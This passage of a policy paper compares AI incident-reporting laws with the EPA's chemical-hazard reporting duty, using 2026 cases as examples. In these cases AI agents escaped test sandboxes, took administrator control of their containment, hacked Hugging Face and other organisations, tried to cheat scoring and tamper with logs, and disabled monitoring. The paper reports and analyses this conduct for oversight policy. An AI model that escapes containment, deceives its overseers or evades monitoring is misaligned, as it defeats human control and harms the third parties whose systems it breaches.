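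Bendectin shows that liability can lead a company to do research but can also make it pay for harm its product probably did not cause. Richard Pierce, a law professor who agreed that the present rules discourage testing, warned that there is no natural limit to how much testing a court might expect. Courts could reduce this danger by requiring only the tests that an early warning made obviously necessary, such as a proper pregnancy study after the 1981 blood results.

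Rewards for informants could make discovery more likely and faster. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can receive at least 15% of what the government recovers. Shapira and Zingales propose similar rewards for reporting pollution, and say that reward schemes for tax and securities fraud have exposed misconduct. Many DuPont employees knew about PFOA, and one later said he had kept quiet because he had a family to support.

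They suggest that one of these employees would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. But 15% of DuPont's $10.25 million penalty would have been only about $1.5 million, perhaps too little to compensate for a lost career in a town that depended on the plant. A reward of tens of millions would require much larger penalties, or a share of what the company pays its victims. Because informants can reveal only what someone in the company already knows, rewards could also give executives another reason not to commission a study that might reveal harm, unless regulators can order it.

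## Reporting duties for AI developers, in force and proposed

Companies that train the most capable AI models must now report certain events to authorities in California and the European Union, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require prompt reports of incidents, most of which must involve actual harm, but none contains a general duty like Section 8(e). The government learns of a worrying test result, if at all, from a periodic summary or a document the developer prepares before release. Some bills in Congress would bring the duty closer to Section 8(e).

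The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards, calls an event in which an AI system causes harm an "incident", and one that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". In these terms, Section 8(e) is a duty to report hazards. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, used the OECD's definitions to propose a national reporting system that would cover both incidents and hazards, including dangerous capabilities such as helping people make biological weapons.

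Suppose a large American company that also sells models in Europe is testing an unreleased model. Its staff find that the model can guide someone with no scientific training through making a nerve agent, with help that is not publicly available. They repeat the test and get the same result. The company's engineers already use the model for programming, but nobody outside the company has access to it, and no one has been harmed. A chemical company with equally strong evidence that its solvent was dangerous would have 30 days to notify EPA.

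### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

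- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorisation, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

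Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. Under the first item, a developer need not report that a foreign intelligence service has stolen its best model unless the theft results in death or injury. The first three items require actual harm, but deception is reportable even if it harms nobody, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is only partly right when it describes California's and New York's definitions as requiring actual harm.

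The deception item covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model switches off its monitoring and lies about it in a test designed to see whether it would, the developer need not report the result. The developer must report the same behavior if it occurs during an ordinary test of programming skill and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

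The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers run many tests designed to elicit misbehavior, and a bad result may reflect the test more than the model. But a developer that suspects deception will design a test to look for it, so the exclusion also exempts some of the most carefully gathered evidence from reporting. EPA has no similar exclusion for animal studies, regardless of dose.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model.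 The statute does not require the underlying data, whereas Section 8(e) covers such data under the Elementis ruling.

#### Summaries of internal risks

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This can bring adverse findings to the state before any harm occurs. The summaries are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, although a developer may set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

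In the nerve agent example, the company has no incident to report, because nobody has died, no catastrophic risk has materialised and the model has not deceived anyone. Whether the finding belongs in the next summary depends on how the company reads "internal use". It could argue that its engineers use the model only to write software, so the danger would come from customers after release. Another company might include the finding because a malicious employee could misuse the model. Even then, the state might wait three months for the finding and would receive only a summary of it.

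If the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report, which Brookings, a research institute, notes includes the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. If it abandons the model or keeps it for its own use, it never has to publish the results.

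#### Secrecy, penalties and employees

Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's Public Records Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the state can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The exemption protects information that could help attackers, but it will also make it hard for outsiders to discover that the state has ignored a warning. Reporters discovered EPA's neglect of the GenX notices partly because those notices were in a public database.

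Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no such penalty for failing to do so. The maximum penalty under Section 8(e) grows daily and passes $1 million after 21 days without a report. SB 53 does not specify whether each day a report is late counts as a new violation, so the attorney general might have to argue that it does, as EPA did against DuPont and Elementis.

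The protection for employees is broader than the duty on their employers. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly.

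A safety researcher at the company in the example might therefore have legal protection for telling the attorney general about the nerve agent result, although the company has no duty to report it promptly. The researcher would first have to judge that an unreleased model poses a substantial danger to the public. Section 8(e) can also require individual employees to report, which none of the AI laws in force does.

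### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, had a broader reporting trigger. It covered certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm followed. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, these included a model acting without a user's request and unauthorised access to a model's weights. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report after learning of an incident, or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

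Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. But New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadline applies to fewer events.

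*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul described the 72-hour period as starting once a developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a developer could delay its report by investigating slowly. Section 8(e) leaves less room for this because its period begins as soon as the firm has the information.

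The nerve agent result is not reportable as an incident under the amended act, for the same reasons as in California. It probably would not have been reportable under the original act either, because the model did what the testers asked. The original act might well have covered an attempt by the model to order the ingredients on its own initiative. The amended act would cover such an attempt only if it caused harm or involved the kind of deception described in California's definition. The amended act also appears to include California's periodic summaries of internal risks, but it is just as unclear whether those would cover the result.

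Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which would have received them under the original act. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the earlier maximums as $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher.

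An earlier version of New York's act, summarised by the National Law Review, prohibited retaliation against employees who disclosed substantial risks of critical harm. The final act has no whistleblower section comparable to California's, so employees must rely on New York's general labour law, which protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, and all three states now cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

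### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to smaller models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of such models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

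The definition of a serious incident again depends on harm. It is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers much smaller events than California's law does. If a person used a model's instructions to poison ten people, killing one, the EU would require the provider to report the poisoning once it learned of the model's role. California probably would not, because the poisoning would have caused far fewer than 50 casualties and involved neither a loss of control nor deception of the developer. But the nerve agent test has not led to any harm, so it is not a serious incident in the EU either.

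The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these obligations. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories have two days to make an initial report about disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

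The Code deals with adverse findings mainly through a separate document, the Model Report, which a signatory must send to the AI Office before putting a model on the EU market. The signatory must include its evaluation results and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the company in the example wants to sell its model in Europe, it will have to disclose the nerve agent result and explain what it has done about it.

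Signatories must also update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". If the company discovered the capability after release, it would have to update the report without waiting for someone to use the capability. This is the closest rule now in force to Section 8(e), although its deadline is looser and it binds only signatories.

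The EU rules are much weaker before a model is released. Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its scope became important after the incidents of 2026. In the example, the company could argue that its model is still in development, while the Commission might answer that engineers who use it every day have put it into service.

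Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must protect trade secrets and other confidential material in the reports. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same month, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. But the directive mainly protects people who report breaches of the law. If a company had broken no rule by keeping the nerve agent result private, an employee in the EU who disclosed it would be less certain of protection than one in California.

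### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would widen the duty to report. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's but omits the words about death and injury, so a developer would have to report stolen weights or "loss of control" of a model even if nobody was hurt. The bill keeps the exclusion for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior".

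The other change would cover adverse findings. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large frontier developers would have to report "catastrophic risk arising from their models, including internal use". California's summaries cover only risks from internal use, so the FRONTIER Act would remove the company's best argument for leaving out the nerve agent result. The company would still have to decide whether the risk of mass casualties was "foreseeable and material", and it could exclude information publicly available in substantially similar form. A repeated result involving help that is not publicly available should meet that test.

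The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to any state attorney general who chose to receive them. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarises legislation, describes a confidential channel for incident reports and an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for safety assessments. Trahan's summary does not mention protection for employees.

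Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation that could access their internal records at any time. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This referral duty goes beyond Section 8(e), which places no duty on contract laboratories. However, a capability in an unreleased model might not count as an "imminent" risk, so the verifier might not have to refer it.

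Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train stronger successors without people. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, but the revised bill would set a federal minimum and let states adopt stricter rules.

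Two more recent proposals rely less on developers to report what they find. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and would use independent organisations to evaluate it. The company in the example would presumably have to disclose the nerve agent result to get approval. If it kept the model for internal use, a requirement that applied only to release would not make it disclose the result.

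The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would cover that case. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The evaluators might discover the nerve agent capability themselves before the engineers started using the model. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

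A reporting duty would still be needed even with outside evaluators. Evaluators find what they test for, while a company also learns from its own experiments, its engineers' daily work and its customers' complaints. In 1981, for example, EPA would have had no reason to order the cord-blood test that DuPont ran.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a less prominent bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, comes closest to Section 8(e). It covers more than incidents. Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a duty to report "dangerous capabilities, security breaches, and safety incidents" to the Secretary of Commerce. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* gives the deadline as seven days from learning of the incident, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation and each further day counted as a separate offence.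 The reports would be confidential. The company would probably have to report the nerve agent result as a dangerous capability, provided the government had designated it as a company that must report.

The executive branch may act before Congress does. In October, a White House task force on advanced AI assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting mechanisms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

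### The duties compared

| Law or bill | What a firm must report promptly | To whom and when | Maximum penalty | A dangerous test result before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | EPA, 30 days | $49,772 a day | Reportable, if it concerns a chemical |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's emergency office, 15 days | $1 million per violation | Perhaps in a quarterly summary; published on release |
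| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | New York's financial regulator, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents | AI Office, 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In the Model Report before release, or an update after it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incidents, including harmless thefts of weights | Commerce Department | $1 million a day | Reportable by large developers as a catastrophic risk |
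| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and incidents | Commerce Department, 7 days | $2 million a day | Probably reportable |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For one report filed a year late, the maximum penalty would be $1 million in California if the delay counts as one violation, about $18 million under Section 8(e), $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and $730 million under Moran's bill. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Actual penalties would probably be much lower, as DuPont's was. But even the maximum in California is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, too little to influence a decision about a product worth billions.

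### The arguments for narrow triggers

Supporters of the narrower rules have mostly argued for consistency. New York amended its act to match California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* noted that this could make it easier for companies to comply in several states. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. These requests are reasonable, since a company dealing with a crisis should not have to write four different reports. But the case for consistency doesn't explain why California chose the trigger that New York copied.

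California had considered a broader reporting duty in SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. Much like New York's original act, the bill would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. An analysis for the California Legislature of the bill's successor, SB 53, described a duty to report incidents "that have materialized".

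The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act also argued for a limited scope. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte warned against "undermining American innovation" and promised developers clear rules, and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering only a handful of companies. These arguments better support limiting who must report than limiting what they must report. If a company sent 100 notices a year and each cost ten times EPA's estimate for a chemical notice, the total would be about $5 million, or 1.5% of the minimum annual AI spending that would make a company a "large" developer under the bill.

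A better argument for an incident trigger is that incidents are easier to identify. Everyone can agree that a person has died, whereas 3M complained that firms cannot easily tell when contamination becomes reportable under Section 8(e). Test results are even harder to interpret, because a model that fails at a task may succeed with a better prompt. But the thresholds in SB 53 are so high that this advantage matters little. If an AI system contributed to an attack with more than 50 casualties, a report 15 days later might explain the model's role, but the state would already know about the attack.

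Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a finding trigger could also discourage testing. This problem is smaller for AI developers than for chemical companies. The think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus among regulators on safety frameworks, which explain how developers will assess and control serious risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one, so they cannot easily stop testing for weapons capabilities. But they choose many of the tests and thresholds themselves, and a strict duty to report could tempt them to choose ones that rarely produce a bad result.

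Critics of narrow triggers argue that the government needs to know about a danger while it can still act. Moran's office said the United States had lacked a "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". According to the trade publication PYMNTS, Moran thought a separate bill on reporting was more likely to win bipartisan support than a section of a larger one. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff favoured independent monitors who would "evaluate the risks, report them and ensure transparency".

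Some critics worry more that a weak federal law would block stronger ones. Hashim (2026) made this argument in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, about a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. A weak federal reporting rule could also displace stronger state rules even if federal law did not override them. New York's new office can accept federal rules in place of its own incident reports, and California's law gives its emergency office a similar power. If Congress required reports only after serious harm, both states could adopt that standard without another vote in their legislatures.

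## The AI security incidents of 2026 and how authorities learned of them

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Most authorities seem to have learned of these incidents from company blog posts and the press, much as EPA learned of DuPont's PFOA data from an opposing lawyer.

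### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI tests its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have no open route to the internet. For these tests, it removes the safeguards that limit hacking in its products, to measure what a model can do without them. The table draws on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
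|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another on an internal system and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed both |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Traced it to a hacking test and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal system until it failed | Found that agents had taken administrator control, and shut the system down |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
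| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Set off another alert | Stopped the tests, linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the break-in, but different people knew about them. The staff who investigated the June alert worked out that agents were using the internal system as a message board. The leaders who handled the system failure a week later did not know this, or what the other team had seen in May. They fixed the flaw they had found, told the maker of the affected software about it within a day, and let the tests resume.

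OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day says only that they could have.

### From the break-in to the announcement

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating the new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face thus learned who was responsible a week after the attack ended. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

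The state of California later gave a less favourable account, in which OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's dates show that its own alert came first, although it needed Hugging Face's help to understand it. When Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had taken days to connect its agents to the attack, the company complained of "several inaccuracies" without identifying them, according to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. Reuters gave the same dates for the intrusion, 11 to 13 July, as OpenAI's technical report.

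It is less clear when any authority heard from OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that week that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. This leaves open which authorities OpenAI contacted and whether they knew before the public did.

Hugging Face's first notice was incomplete, and the company corrected it as it learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a fuller reconstruction on 27 July, later edits to the stated length of the attack, and a correction on 30 July about other organisations' roles. The early notice was still useful because it gave OpenAI something to compare with its own alert three days later.

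### Did California's law require a report?

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. However, KQED overstated the law when it wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking.

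OpenAI therefore arguably did have to report the break-in as a case of deception. Outside investigators found that the agents tried to trick the scoring system and tamper with logs, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about agents taking dangerous actions that no human directed. However, deception must be reported only if it also shows a greater catastrophic risk, and the agents were trying to pass a test. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a court might well not have required one.

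If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

A later finding may fit the law better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents deceived the company while doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, though OpenAI could still dispute how much the behavior added to catastrophic risk.

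### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had used a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers.

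The investigators could publish only what OpenAI did not redact. In their opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The scope was a greater limitation, because OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on that week and on the models' behavior. The public account of what OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June, and why they did not act on it, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

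METR had already called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigations. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of earlier incidents across the major AI companies.

### The number of known incidents grows

On 28 July OpenAI updated its first announcement to say that, during the attack on Hugging Face, agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that they had entered a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI said it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale.

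The press reported more cases in September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five AI companies, cites reports that agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. It also cites a false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

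*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports, citing the state's complaint, that by November OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had acknowledged more than 80 to California's investigators. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI's statement of 28 July may have been accurate, but the public could not judge because it had details of only about a third of the cases.

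### How the states responded

On 4 August fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running such tests. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relied on accounts from Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company on 24 August, and California served one on 30 September.

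California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance as legal grounds on its first page. It does not cite SB 53 there, but the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so it can be used to enforce other statutes.

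The state's main complaint about secrecy is that, after investigators began asking questions, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) summarized this as an accusation of obstructing state investigations. Obstruction differs from failing to report because it can happen only once the state knows enough to ask questions.

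OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had found. Pusateri said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behavior, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. OpenAI did publish far more about its failures than DuPont did about PFOA, but that does not answer the claim that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents.

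California seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the cases by searching the transcripts of its hacking tests. Anthropic urged other companies to do the same.

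Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. That search missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. Anthropic had run the tests itself, and it disclosed these incidents late because it had not looked for them.

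In all four cases Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, this assessment contradicted the explanation Anthropic had given in July. The two explanations are partly compatible, since the configuration error explains how the models reached the internet and the recklessness explains why they carried on. But a regulator told only about the error would have thought the problem much easier to fix.

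Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As written, the agreement gives METR considerably broader access than it had at OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the first to know of another incident because it was running the test. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access in that test was intentional.

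Meta and Google confirmed their cases after these disclosures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs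 and change how it designs its models.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) noted that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

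The exemption is OpenAI's best argument regarding the research model that led the attack, because the company never intended to release that model. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI was already selling a version of it with its safeguards in place. The Act also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could say that it never planned a real-world test, and the Commission could reply that Hugging Face's servers were real regardless of OpenAI's plans. If the companies win this argument, the Act will not cover the tests in which these incidents happened, although it will still cover the models people buy.

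### What METR learned from withheld examples

On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to safeguards or training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

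Anthropic had shown METR some examples that it left out of the public report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. It also chose to let an outside reviewer see them and publish a critical conclusion. But anyone who had only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and under SB 53 California may receive little more than a summary.

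### What a duty like Section 8(e) would have required

The table shows when a notice about each finding would have been due if a duty worded like Section 8(e) had applied to OpenAI's models. It covers EPA's 30-day deadline and three shorter ones, and takes 26 May as the date of the first sighting. The break-in began on 11 July.

| Finding | 30 days (EPA) | 15 days (California) | 7 days (Moran's bill) | 72 hours (New York) |
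|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: messages and internet access | 25 June | 10 June | 2 June | 29 May |
| 27 June: alert traced to a hacking test | 27 July | 12 July | 4 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: agents had administrator control | 4 August | 20 July | 12 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face | 19 August | 4 August | 27 July | 23 July |

The finding of 5 July was clearly reportable. Agents with strong hacking skills had, without being asked, taken over part of the system that was supposed to contain them. Under EPA's approach, OpenAI could not have stayed silent on the grounds that no outsider had been hurt or that it had repaired the flaw. A 30-day deadline would have been far too long, because the agents were back on the internet three days later. EPA also requires a telephone call in an emergency, but OpenAI's staff thought they had solved the problem and would have had no reason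 to call.

Under EPA's deadline, only the May sighting would have led to a notice before the break-in, and it is less clear that it had to be reported. An agent that goes online to find a missing file might look like ordinary cheating on a task, which developers see often. OpenAI could have called the finding corroborative, as Elementis did with its cancer study. Anthropic's Mythos had already broken out of an isolated system that spring, although a researcher had challenged it to. The messages were less familiar, and OpenAI's report describes what they led to as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

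By 27 June the case for reporting was much stronger. EPA expects firms to combine weak signs, and OpenAI had now seen the same behavior twice, a month apart, the second time in a test of hacking. Under Section 8(e), it would have been no excuse that the two groups of staff had not told each other what they saw, just as a chemical company would not be excused because its executives had not heard of a study.

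Even a notice filed on 25 June would have given an authority only 16 days to understand it and intervene. EPA took far longer than that to follow up 3M's first notice on PFOS. The duty would more probably have helped inside OpenAI. Someone preparing a notice about the May sighting would have had to ask what the agents were doing and whether they had stopped, and the June alert would then have reached a person who knew.

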